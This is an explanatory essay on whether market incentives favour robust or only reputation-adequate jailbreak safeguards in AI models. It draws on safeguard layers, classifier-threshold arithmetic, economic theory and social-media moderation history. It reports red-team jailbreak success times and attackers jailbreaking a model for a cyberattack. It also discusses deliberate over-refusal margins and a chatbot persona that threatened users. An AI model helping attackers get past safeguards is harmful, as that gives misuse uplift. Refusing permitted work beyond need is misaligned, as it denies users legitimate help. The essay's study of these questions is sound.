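# Whether market incentives favor robust or merely reputation-adequate jailbreak safeguards

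## Jailbreak safeguards and the two standards they can be built to

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text, and some of what they learn could help a person make a weapon or break into a computer network. The companies that develop the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, therefore add safeguards, which are any measures that stop a model from helping with prohibited uses. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.

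Two commercial pressures affect how strong a developer makes its jailbreak safeguards. Customers may stop using a model that refuses too many harmless requests (over-refusal), and the developer's reputation may suffer when the public learns that its model helped someone do harm. Together these pressures could lead a developer to build safeguards that withstand a determined attacker, or to stop at safeguards that keep embarrassing failures out of the news.

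### One bad answer and a universal jailbreak

Xander Davies works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that red-teams models, meaning it attacks them with their developers' cooperation to find weaknesses. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), he distinguishes a model saying something toxic once from a universal jailbreak, which he likens to a recipe because an attacker can use it repeatedly to get harmful and accurate information.

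The difference matters because serious harm usually takes many steps. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic concludes, after consulting biosecurity specialists about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, that a model would help mostly with long processes that require repeated interactions. Someone who extracts one answer but is refused on every later question has gained little. Anthropic therefore does not aim its strongest protections at single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of a known nerve agent.

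Researchers define "universal" jailbreaks differently, so counts from different testers are hard to compare. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) requires a method that turns any question into a prompt the model answers as well as it would without safeguards. The testing nonprofit FAR.AI, in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks that draw out detailed, accurate answers to the majority of questions in a domain.

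Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) divides jailbreaks that fall short of universal into narrow ones, which unlock one specific harmful behavior, and minor ones, which only reach requests the developer had blocked as a precaution. Severity also depends on uplift, which is what the model lets a person do that other available tools don't. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw that month would have rated as severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate at zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Some jailbreaks also damage the model's abilities, so that it complies but answers badly. A screenshot of such an answer can look as alarming as any other, even though the answer would be of little use to someone trying to make a weapon.

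### How the layers fit together

No single safeguard stops every attack, so developers combine several, an approach called defense in depth. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts safeguards by function: system safeguards prevent users from getting harmful behavior out of a model, access safeguards keep dangerous users away from it, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective as attackers learn new methods.

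The innermost layer is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests. Developers also surround the model with safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that scan requests or answers and block those they flag as dangerous. Anthropic trained its version, the Constitutional Classifiers, on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and prohibited uses. The list permits help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but prohibits help with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. Anthropic reports that the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%.

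Other layers work more slowly. Offline monitoring runs more powerful classifiers on conversations afterward. This is too late to stop an answer, but it shows the developer how often the real-time classifiers miss and which new jailbreaks are in use. In the system Clymer and colleagues describe, users who keep making suspicious requests are suspended, then warned, then banned, and identity checks make it hard for them to return under another name. Human reviewers refer the worst cases to the police.

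Access controls determine which users get which version of a model. Anthropic exempts vetted organizations from certain classifier blocks. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI is at first limiting the advanced cybersecurity abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model to a small group of testers, and plans to widen access for defenders later. Maintenance consists of paying outsiders who report jailbreaks, watching the forums and black markets where people trade them, and retraining the classifiers on each new jailbreak. Anthropic aims to retrain within days to weeks.

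OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the model itself and was left to the classifiers and monitoring.

Customers notice refusals and blocked answers but not offline monitoring, reporting bounties or the speed of retraining, so a developer could spend less on the last three without a buyer seeing any difference in a demonstration.

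Nearly all of this depends on the developer running the model on machines it controls. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose numerical parameters the developer has published, can remove the refusal training and run the model without classifiers. Davies reports much less progress on safeguards for these models.

### Two attackers, two standards

The AI Security Institute advises developers to state what a safeguard must prevent and which attacker they have in mind. The robust and reputation-adequate standards differ on both points.

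A reputation-adequate safeguard has to stop a casual user who types a harmful request more or less plainly, perhaps tries a trick seen on social media, and posts a screenshot if it works. Refusal training and a light filter are usually enough for this. A safeguard built for worst-case robustness has to resist a skilled attacker who knows earlier jailbreaks, can spend days trying, and doesn't want publicity.

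Anthropic's safety policy has levels that roughly correspond to the two standards. Its baseline, AI Safety Level 2, calls for a usage policy, refusal training, automated detection and channels for reporting problems. Level 3, which the company first applied to a released model in May 2025, requires safeguards that are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". The match is imperfect because Anthropic assigns levels by how dangerous a model's abilities are, and it meant Level 2 for models that could not do much harm, not to protect its reputation. Still, comparing the levels shows that moving from the reputation-adequate standard to the robust one involves threat modeling, several independent layers, expert red-teaming, fast repair and continuous monitoring.

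Robustness comes in degrees, and testers usually measure it by the time or money an attacker needs. Davies's team broke every system it tested, but one model took about 10 minutes, using an attack that was already public, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues propose a practical test that does not require full robustness. Red-teamers record how many harmful requests they can fulfill for each hour spent evading the safeguards, and the developer compares that effort with the time would-be attackers are willing to spend. By this test, a safeguard is strong enough if most of them would give up.

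FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, which accompanies its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), addresses attackers who copy published techniques and are more skilled than casual users but not experts. FAR.AI asks developers to defend against readily accessible attacks with methods already common in the industry, and warns that meeting the standard does not make a model secure.

A model can meet either of the two standards while failing the other. The benchmark group MLCommons tested 39 models and found none that scored as well under jailbreak attack as in ordinary use, so good behavior with casual users is weak evidence of robustness. The reverse also happens. Davies's team took about five hours to get past one model's safeguards on biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes on other kinds of harm. People can therefore post toxic output from a model within days of its release even if its biological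 safeguards are among the best available. Viral screenshots and strong test results are both poor guides to a model's safeguards unless the reader knows which harm they concern.

### What a threshold costs

A safety classifier typically gives each request or answer a score for how dangerous it looks, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking starts. Lowering that threshold blocks more harmful content but also blocks more innocent users.

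As an invented example, suppose a developer handles 100 million requests a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful. The developer would receive 1,000 harmful requests a day among almost 100 million harmless ones.

| Classifier | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 950 | 50 | about 500,000 |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.05% | 950 | 50 | about 50,000 |
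| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.05% | 800 | 200 | about 50,000 |

Because harmful requests are so rare, the first classifier refuses more than 500 harmless requests for every harmful one it stops, even though it sounds accurate. Getting from the first row to the second takes a better classifier, which requires research and computing power. A developer that only raises the old classifier's threshold will also catch less harm, which the third row represents with a guess of 80%. Compared with the first row, that developer wrongly refuses 450,000 fewer requests a day and lets through 150 more harmful ones, or 3,000 refusals avoided for each additional harmful request. Customers notice wrongful refusals, but hardly anybody will ever hear of the additional harmful requests.

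The 95% catch rate also overstates how well the classifier stops a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, a person who tried 20 times would get through at least once with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from their failures and account bans limit how many times they can try. Still, a catch rate that is good enough to protect a company's reputation may do little against a patient attacker, which is why monitoring and bans matter so much to the stricter standard.

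Some developers deliberately accept more over-refusal. They block a band of probably harmless requests, called a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for any earlier launch. The extra refusals fall more heavily on professionals authorized to test a company's defenses, because their requests are much the same as an attacker's and can be distinguished only by context, which Anthropic describes as "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?"

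Developers can soften the trade-off by treating users differently. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it has flagged as potentially high-risk, so other users do not face the extra refusals. *Safety overview* (2026) also claims, based on OpenAI's own tests, that Astra handles unsafe requests better than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones. Outside researchers can check such claims by measuring both kinds of error together, as *FORTRESS* (2025) does. The benchmark pairs each of its 500 adversarial prompts with a harmless version, so a model cannot score well on both by refusing everything. The balance between risk and usefulness varied considerably among the models it tested.

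### Market pressure and government pressure

The market here consists of four groups. Consumers decide whether to subscribe, cancel or switch to a competitor. Deployers, the businesses that build products on another company's model, choose a supplier and worry about what the model might say under their own brand. Investors factor growth and scandal into a company's valuation. Insurers decide which AI-related losses to cover and at what premium. All four can respond only to what they know. Misuse that nobody connects to a particular model doesn't reduce its developer's sales, so market pressure depends heavily on attribution, meaning that someone publicly establishes that a given model helped cause a given harm.

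Governments also influence developers from outside the market, through laws, investigations and orders. When the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, after learning of a reported jailbreak, Anthropic suspended the model and trained a new classifier. Those changes should not be credited to the market, because customers did not cause them. A government agency that buys a model, however, counts as a customer. Liability law is harder to classify, because legislators and courts write the rules while insurers and investors factor them into prices. It can also work against safety. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that a developer may prefer not to answer a jailbreak report, since a written record could later help plaintiffs prove negligence.

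Anthropic accepts reports of CBRN jailbreaks only through a restricted program with a confidentiality agreement, but anyone may report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 and publish it after coordinating the timing with the company. The open channel followed the export controls, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure explains the difference more than the severity of the risk does. The timing fits, but the example covers only one company, and the inference about its motives comes from people who campaign for open reporting.

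### What evidence would settle the question

Models do not automatically become more robust as they become more capable. Davies found only a weak correlation between a model's score on a general science benchmark and its resistance to attack (an R² of 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation), and he attributes the large gains to targeted investment. Developers therefore have to choose to pay for robustness, and the question is whether customers and financiers give them a reason to.

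If the market favors robust safeguards, buyers should choose models based on robustness itself. Deployers would ask for the results of attack tests and pay more for models that do well, and insurers would charge less to cover those models. A developer whose model was jailbroken in an independent test would lose business, or would fix the model before any government stepped in. Developers would also spend more on preventing harms that customers never see.

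If the market favors reputation-adequate safeguards, protection should be strongest where failures are easy to capture in a screenshot. Developers with weak defenses against expert attackers would keep growing, documented misuse would not affect sales, and businesses would spend their money on filters against rude or off-brand output. Major improvements would tend to result from government action or a developer's own convictions.

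A developer's motives for building strong safeguards are hard to identify when several are plausible. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two leading models and none in two others, although all four compete for much the same customers. Demand from those customers cannot by itself explain this difference. The developers may differ in what they believe, which buyers they want to attract, or how soon they expect regulation. Distinguishing these explanations requires evidence of what each developer did before and after a particular pressure changed.

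## What economic theory predicts about safeguard investment

A developer that cares only about profit will keep strengthening a safeguard as long as each additional dollar of cost saves it more than a dollar. The developer pays for building and running the safeguard and loses revenue when customers' requests are refused, but it can expect to lose less from misuse. Economists have studied similar decisions in medicine, used cars, accident law and software. Most of their results suggest that such a developer will neglect the misuse that does the most harm, but this prediction depends on a few quantities and can reverse when they change.

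### The developer's calculation

The loss a developer should expect each year from one type of misuse is:

successful misuses per year × chance of attribution × loss to the developer when attribution happens

The last term cannot exceed what the company is worth, because a company cannot lose more than it has. The expected harm to society is the expected number of successful misuses times the average harm from each, including harm that no one traces to a model.

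Suppose a developer faces two types of misuse. Users draw embarrassing outputs from its model 100 times a year. Each incident costs society $2 million and has a 0.5 chance of being publicly attributed to the company, which would then also lose $2 million. Catastrophic misuse has a 0.01 chance of happening in any year and, if it happens, a 0.2 chance of being attributed. It would cost society $500 billion and, if attributed, would cost the company $5 billion.

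The developer therefore expects to lose $100 million a year from embarrassing outputs and $10 million from catastrophic misuse. Society's expected annual costs are $200 million from embarrassing outputs and $5 billion from catastrophic misuse. Because the developer bears half the cost of embarrassing outputs but only one five-hundredth of the cost of catastrophes, it has a stronger financial incentive to prevent embarrassing outputs, even though catastrophes cost society more.

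If attribution becomes certain and a catastrophe costs the company $50 billion, its expected loss from catastrophic misuse rises to $500 million, five times the figure for embarrassing outputs. Neither change alone would make catastrophic misuse the larger expected loss. Certain attribution with the old $5 billion loss gives $50 million, and a $50 billion loss with the old probability of attribution gives $100 million, the same as for embarrassing outputs.

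How much the developer should spend on each risk also depends on how quickly spending reduces it. Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, uses a formula in which every dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. His figures imply that risk falls tenfold for every $20 million. A company then stops once its remaining expected loss is about $8.7 million, because beyond that point another dollar saves less than a dollar. Applying his formula to the invented developer gives these results:

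| Type of misuse | Expected loss to developer | Expected loss to society | Spending that pays for the developer | Spending that pays for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embarrassing outputs | $100 million | $200 million | $21 million | $27 million |
| Catastrophic, attribution 0.2, company loses $5 billion | $10 million | $5 billion | $1 million | $55 million |
| Catastrophic, attribution 1, company loses $50 billion | $500 million | $5 billion | $35 million | $55 million |

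The table leaves out revenue lost to refusals. If this loss doubled the cost of each tenfold reduction to $40 million, the first dollar spent on preventing catastrophic misuse would save the developer only 58 cents in the original case. The developer would therefore spend nothing on preventing it, although the socially optimal amount would still be about $98 million. Preventing embarrassing outputs would still justify spending about $30 million.

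Refusal training that a developer adds to avoid embarrassment also makes the model refuse direct requests for help with a weapon. A developer that spends nothing extra on preventing catastrophic misuse therefore still gets some protection against it, roughly at the reputation-adequate standard.

### Harm larger than the company

The limit on a company's loss is a familiar problem in accident law. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyzes people and firms that can cause more harm than they can pay for. A firm with $1 million that might cause $10 million of harm can lose only $1 million, so it takes precautions suited to a much smaller accident. It also buys too little liability insurance, because part of the premium would cover damages it could not have paid itself.

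Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst quoted by Baker, applies the same reasoning to AI developers. Ball argues that if someone used an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that did $5 trillion of damage, the lawsuits would far exceed the company's value, which he put at $800 billion. Any catastrophe that large would already end the company, so it has "little incentive" to pay now to avoid one.

In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball opposes almost all AI regulation other than state management of catastrophic risk. Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 5/12/2026*, quotes him calling this the one niche he supports. Ball has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team, as he announced in Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

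Baker accepts the argument but thinks "little incentive" is too vague. He gives the $5 trillion event a 1 in 10,000 chance, which makes preventing it worth $500 million to society. Much of a company's value is goodwill that would vanish before the lawsuits ended, so he assumes the company could pay at most $400 billion, which makes prevention worth only $40 million to it. By his formula, the company would spend $13.3 million on prevention, while society would want it to spend $35.2 million.

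The $22 million difference is small for a company of that size, but if the company spent only $13.3 million, society would still face an expected loss of about $109 million, against $8.7 million if it spent the full amount. (Baker gives $122 million, which matches his formula if it includes the company's spending.) The result depends on risk continuing to fall tenfold for every $20 million spent. Attackers who learn from each failure could make later reductions much more expensive.

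The ceiling on a company's losses explains less than Ball's example suggests. An $800 billion company could in principle pay for the full $500 billion of harm in the invented case, but it expects to lose only $5 billion because victims may not identify the model, sue, or win in court. Rising valuations also raise the ceiling. Khomyn reports in *Anthropic's record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights the growing risks* that Anthropic expects to go public at up to $2 trillion, which is still well short of the damage in Ball's example.

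Khomyn calls AI safety a public good because each developer bears only part of the losses from a failure but keeps the rewards of moving fast. Her conclusion that safety investments will deliver negative returns unless governments set standards is too strong, because the invented developer profits from its first $21 million of protection against embarrassment and even from its first $1 million against catastrophe. Her argument is stronger for spending beyond those amounts.

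Lawmakers can directly change the size of the company's loss. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have shielded developers of the most capable models from liability for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage, X-Risk Daily reports. A developer with this shield would have little to fear from a catastrophe except damage to its reputation. OpenAI initially supported the bill but withdrew its support on May 12, 2026, according to X-Risk Daily's *OpenAI reverses course, backs mandatory third-party AI safety audits in Illinois* (2026).

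In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) instead proposes strict liability. Courts would treat advanced AI like dynamite blasting, and a developer would pay for the harm it caused however careful it had been. Judges would then not have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a fast-moving field. But Shavell found that the ceiling on what a firm can pay weakens its incentive to take care more under strict liability than under negligence. Under negligence, a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so care may be worthwhile even for a firm that could not pay the full damages.

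Victims would still have to prove which model contributed to the harm. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the Yale Journal on Regulation, calls after-the-fact liability inadequate by itself and in some respects perverse, because society relies on the developers themselves to discover the risks. Ramakrishnan argues that government or neutral experts should oversee models before release.

### What buyers cannot judge

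Customers could in principle supply the pressure that courts do not, by paying more for robust models. To do that, they need to be able to tell which models are robust.

Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the idea of a credence good in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). In their example, a patient whose healthy appendix was removed feels much the same afterward as one who needed the operation, so neither can tell from experience whether the surgeon's advice was honest. Similarly, a bank that runs a chatbot for two years without trouble cannot tell whether the safeguards were robust or whether no skilled attacker tried them. The bank also has less reason to find out than the patient does, because catastrophic misuse would mostly hurt people who never bought the product.

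George Akerlof showed how hidden quality can ruin a market in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). In his example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Sellers value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times that, so every car ought to change hands. But at any price *p* up to 2, only owners of cars with quality below *p* will sell. The average car on offer then has quality *p*/2 and is worth 0.75*p* to a buyer who can't tell the cars apart. Because this is less than the price, buyers won't buy, and trade collapses.

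Nothing like that has happened to AI models, because buyers can judge speed, price and usefulness for themselves. The argument applies more narrowly to robustness, because a developer that spends heavily on it cannot charge more for it if a competitor with weak safeguards makes the same claims.

Akerlof pointed to guarantees, brand names and licensing as ways to restore trust. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a similar scheme for AI, in which government-authorized private bodies would certify developers that opt in, and those developers would be protected from lawsuits over customer misuse. Certification could make robustness visible, but the legal protection would remove one of the main reasons to invest in robustness, so the proposal depends on strict standards. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, doubts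 that the standards would stay strict, because certifiers, like credit-rating agencies, would be paid by the companies they assess.

Similar problems arise inside a company. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) studies workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. When the tasks compete for the same effort, a stronger reward for the measured ones draws effort away from the others. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect what the tests leave out.

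A developer can measure refusals, response times and offensive outputs every day, but it can learn how well its safeguards withstand a determined expert only by paying for a long attack. A product team whose bonuses depend on the daily numbers will tend to work on improving those numbers. Holmström and Milgrom's analysis suggests weakening the bonuses or giving the hard-to-measure work to a separate team.

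*It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* describes a more optimistic view from Ball, who thinks companies will invest in alignment, meaning AI that follows the right values, because it makes products better. He compares it to a car's powertrain rather than its airbags. The essay argues that markets reward control instead, because a company can show customers a model refusing to help with a bioweapon. That is a fair account of what sells, but the demonstration would look much the same if an expert could defeat the safeguard in ten minutes.

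### Attackers who switch models

In *Jailbreaking*, written for the security company Blue41, Tim Van hamme argues that malicious users turn to whichever model is easiest to misuse, often an open-weight model without working safeguards. He has some sympathy with companies that don't worry about jailbreaks today, since he thinks a successful one rarely yields information that is unavailable elsewhere. He expects the danger to grow as models become more capable.

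If one model takes five hours to jailbreak and an equally capable model takes ten minutes, attackers will choose the second. The developer of the better-defended model already avoids most of the misuse, so raising the jailbreak time from five hours to fifty would gain it very little. Society would also gain little until the other developer improved. Each company therefore has a reason to avoid being the easiest target, but much less reason to go further.

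A well-known developer can lose its dangerous users to a model with weaker safeguards and still attract all the people who want to embarrass it, because a damaging screenshot of an obscure chatbot is of no use to them. Displacement therefore strengthens the tendency to put reputation first.

The most capable model is an exception because an attacker who needs an ability that only it has cannot switch to another. Its developer therefore faces more of the misuse, and investigators are more likely to trace that misuse to its model because they have fewer models to suspect. In theory, this gives the leading developer the strongest commercial reason to build robust safeguards, but that reason weakens as competitors catch up. Once an open-weight model has the same ability, even perfect safeguards on the original would prevent little harm.

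### The economics of software security

Software companies faced many of these incentives before AI developers did. In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that many security failures result from poor incentives rather than poor technology. In one of his examples, American banks had to prove that a customer who disputed a cash machine withdrawal was wrong, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. The European banks grew careless and suffered more fraud, even though they spent more on security.

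Anderson also explained why software companies released insecure products. In markets where customers converge on one leading product, releasing first can matter more than having few flaws, so companies benefit from releasing early and fixing flaws later. As in Akerlof's market, buyers who can't tell secure software from insecure software won't pay more for security. AI developers also compete to release first, though customers may find it easier to switch models than operating systems.

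Investors react to security flaws. *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (2007), by Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal, examined software companies' share prices after public reports of vulnerabilities. On average, a company lost about 0.6% of its market value when a report appeared. The loss was larger when the flaw was severe, when the company had no patch ready, and when the company was small or in a competitive market.

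For an $800 billion company, 0.6% is $4.8 billion, coincidentally almost the same amount the hypothetical developer would lose from an attributed catastrophe. Ordinary software flaws may be a poor guide to jailbreaks, but the study is evidence that bad security news can cost a company far more than the repair. Every report in the sample identified the product and its flaw, so it was already clear which company was responsible. Companies without a repair lost more, which also suggests that investors reward quick fixes. A developer can provide those by retraining its classifiers after each public jailbreak, even if it did not make them robust beforehand.

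### Reputation as a long-lived asset

A developer that expects to be in business for decades may protect its reputation more carefully than a one-year calculation would justify. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argue that a company earning a premium for quality will keep its promises if the future profits it would lose by cheating exceed the money it would save. This holds only if customers can eventually discover the cheating.

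This argument suggests that the invented case set the company's loss from a catastrophe too low, at $5 billion. With a 0.2 chance of attribution, catastrophic misuse becomes the developer's larger concern once the company expects to lose more than $50 billion if blamed. That is about 6% of the value of an $800 billion company, or 2.5% for one worth $2 trillion. A company known to have helped cause $500 billion of harm could easily lose that much. If its managers believe this, catastrophic misuse should be their first concern even with poor attribution. At a loss of $50 billion, though, they would still count only $100 million of society's $5 billion expected cost.

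Managers may have shorter horizons than the company. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% a year, an executive who neglects the risk for ten years has about a 90% chance of seeing no catastrophe. Public shareholders could add to the pressure to focus on the short term. *Anthropic's IPO*, an opinion piece published by Savage Minds, cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure and cannot cancel about 80% of it. The piece argues that these commitments, combined with quarterly guidance to investors, would discourage any pause in development. They would also make it harder for the company to accept losing revenue to refusals.

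Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, are more hopeful about commercial pressure. They expect robust systems to attract customers and make higher-stakes uses possible, and they call robustness work "key to further commercializing AI systems". They sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and considered how reputation, regulation and usefulness might motivate each kind of research. Ten of the papers, or 13%, concerned robustness. The companies may have done more robustness work than they published, since publishing a defense can help attackers.

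Their definition of robustness covers acceptable performance on any unusual input, not only jailbreaks, and their examples of demanding uses include surgical robots and driverless cars. A hospital will pay for reliability because it suffers directly when its robot fails, whereas a successful jailbreak mostly harms people other than the buyer and seller. Their example of reputational damage is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened users through an alter ego called Sydney. Even a reputation-adequate safeguard is meant to prevent such a visible failure. Some spending on reliability will still help against jailbreaks, because adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to make it fail, can improve both reliability and jailbreak resistance.

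Delaney and colleagues left the companies' values out of their analysis, so they did not try to predict a developer's spending out of conviction. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists aggressive filtering of biology requests among the company's safety decisions, and it agrees that the listed decisions were costly.

A company can also protect its reputation by not disclosing misuse, which may cost less than preventing it. Takshashila Institution's *AI Safety is a Market Failure* argues that a developer that discloses misuse risks its valuation and attracts regulators, while competitors that stay silent go unpunished. It responds to Anthropic's disclosure that attackers had jailbroken Claude for a large cyberattack, but gives no figures for the cost of disclosure. Anthropic has since prepared to list its shares at a valuation of up to $2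 trillion, so the disclosure evidently did not ruin it. A company that expects so little punishment can disclose misuse with little risk, but it also has less financial reason to prevent it.

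## The precedent of content moderation on social media

Social media companies faced similar pressures long before AI developers did. They moderate content by removing or hiding posts that break their rules. Users get angry when their harmless posts disappear, but moderating too little can bring the company bad press. The companies' main customers have been advertisers, who dislike seeing their brands next to a terrorist's video.

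### Advertisers leave YouTube and Facebook

In March 2017, the British government suspended its YouTube advertising because public-sector ads had appeared beside homophobic and antisemitic videos. Marks & Spencer and HSBC also withdrew ads, and Google apologized, according to Fortune's *Google Apologizes After YouTube Content Fiasco* (2017). Johnson & Johnson, PepsiCo and McDonald's soon joined them. *Why the YouTube Ad Boycott Could Cost Google $750 Million* (Ingram, 2017) reported an investment firm's estimate of the possible damage, which was less than 1% of the company's annual revenue. *YouTube's bid to grab TV dollars imperiled by advertiser revolt* (2017), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, also predicted little immediate harm, because smaller advertisers supplied much of YouTube's income. The larger risk was to YouTube's plan to attract the big brands that still advertised on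 television.

YouTube tightened its rules, and in December 2017 it announced that Google would have more than 10,000 people working on content that might break them. The investment continued after press coverage faded, but it didn't prevent another scandal in February 2019, when Disney and Nestlé paused their ads after a video blogger showed that predators were commenting on videos of children. YouTube then turned off comments on most videos featuring minors.

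The 2020 boycott of Facebook was larger and better organized. In a campaign called Stop Hate for Profit, civil rights and internet safety groups asked companies to stop advertising there for July. More than 1,100 of the platform's over 9 million advertisers took part, according to Fox Business' *Some Facebook ad boycotters return*. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly told employees that the advertisers would return "soon enough". Revenue for the quarter that included July rose 22% to $21.5 billion, Fortune (2020) reports.

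Facebook could wait because it depended little on its largest advertisers. Search Engine Land's *Did the Facebook Ads boycott actually work?* estimates that the top 100 provided 6% of its revenue, while International Business Times repeats a New York Times figure of 16%. Even if all 100 had stopped advertising for all of July, Facebook would have lost only about 2% to 5% of the quarter's revenue. The pandemic was also pushing shopping and advertising online, so the growth figure doesn't prove that the boycott cost nothing.

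Facebook made concessions. It appointed a civil rights executive, set up teams to study racial bias on its platforms, and banned Holocaust denial. A year later, Stop Hate for Profit's organizers concluded that they had won incremental improvements but not structural change. They thought some of their biggest wins came from other platforms, which hoped to avoid becoming the next target.

### X after its sale

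Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, in October 2022 and relaxed its moderation. Many advertisers stayed away for years. By September 2024, 72 of the platform's 100 biggest advertisers in 2022 had left, according to Digiday's *In wake of Meta moderation shift, advertisers have accepted new status quo*. Advertising revenue fell by about two thirds, from $1.08 billion in the second quarter of 2022 to $367 million in the same quarter of 2026, as Engadget's *We just got our first real look* reports.

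Advertisers named X's looser moderation rules as a key reason for leaving, which makes X the clearest case of a platform losing a large share of its revenue over content. Other causes contributed to the loss, since Musk publicly insulted advertisers and X faced new competitors.

The loss did not make X restore its old policies. In January 2026, the company claimed that 97 of its top 100 advertisers had returned. Digiday's *‘More focused on advertising than ever before’* cites Sensor Tower estimates that 64 of the top 100 spenders of 2022 advertised on X in 2025, and that the group spent about half as much as before. Digiday found that some returning advertisers had stopped seeing X as a clear threat to their brands, though improved safety was not the reason advertisers came back.

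In 2024, X also sued the World Federation of Advertisers, accusing it of organizing an illegal boycott through the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, an alliance of advertising associations, agencies and large platforms (Hill, *Stop hate for profit*, 2025). The federation closed the alliance within days of the lawsuit and agreed not to restart it when it settled with X in July 2026 (TechSpot, *X settles with advertising group after accusing it of coordinating a boycott*, 2026). The US Justice Department has since backed X's attempt to revive its claims against 10 advertisers (MediaPost, *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers*, 2026). Customers who want to press jointly for safety now have to consider the legal risk.

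### Meta loosens its rules

In January 2025, Meta ended its US fact-checking program and relaxed its restrictions on speech about subjects such as gender. Mark Zuckerberg argued that the old system had made too many mistakes and lost users' trust. He also said that Meta would raise the confidence level its automated filters had to reach before removing a post, and acknowledged that this would mean catching less harmful material. An AI developer makes the same tradeoff when it raises a classifier's blocking threshold to reduce over-refusal.

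Many observers saw the change as an attempt to please the incoming Trump administration. Advertisers hardly reacted. Digiday found no boycott, and one agency it interviewed said only one client had paused spending.

Campaign groups argue that the change did harm. The Center for Countering Digital Hate examined nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress and found that violent threats quadrupled from the six months before the change to the six months after. Meta replied that hateful conduct did not become more prevalent in 2025, according to Japan Today's *Threats to U.S. lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (2026). Both claims could be true, since threats against lawmakers are a tiny share of what people post. The comparison spans a change of president, so politics may explain some of the increase.

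Facebook's ban on Holocaust denial remained in Meta's written rules, but enforcement looks weak. The Anti-Defamation League, which helped organize the 2020 boycott, reported 253 hateful or extremist accounts and posts to Instagram, which removed 19, according to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue* (2026). The League has no matching test from before 2025, so its result cannot show how much enforcement declined.

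### What advertisers did not see

Facebook's worst known moderation failure happened in Myanmar, a country that mattered little to its revenue. For years, users there posted calls for violence against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and from August 2017 an army campaign drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. Activists and researchers had been warning the company since 2013. A 2018 Reuters investigation, *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*, found that in early 2015 Facebook had only two reviewers who spoke Burmese.

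In March 2018, UN investigators publicly blamed Facebook for helping to spread hatred in Myanmar. US senators questioned Zuckerberg about it the next month, and by the end of the year the company had about 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers. Facebook could have hired them years earlier at trivial cost, but it acted once prominent investigators had attributed the harm to it, when most of the victims had already been harmed.

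Platforms have invested more steadily in fighting child sexual abuse material. They compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known images. In 2023 the US clearinghouse received more than 36 million reports, most from Meta's services. US law requires companies to report the material they find but not to search for it, so the law only partly explains this work. Criminal liability, widespread public disgust and cheap, accurate image matching also encourage it.

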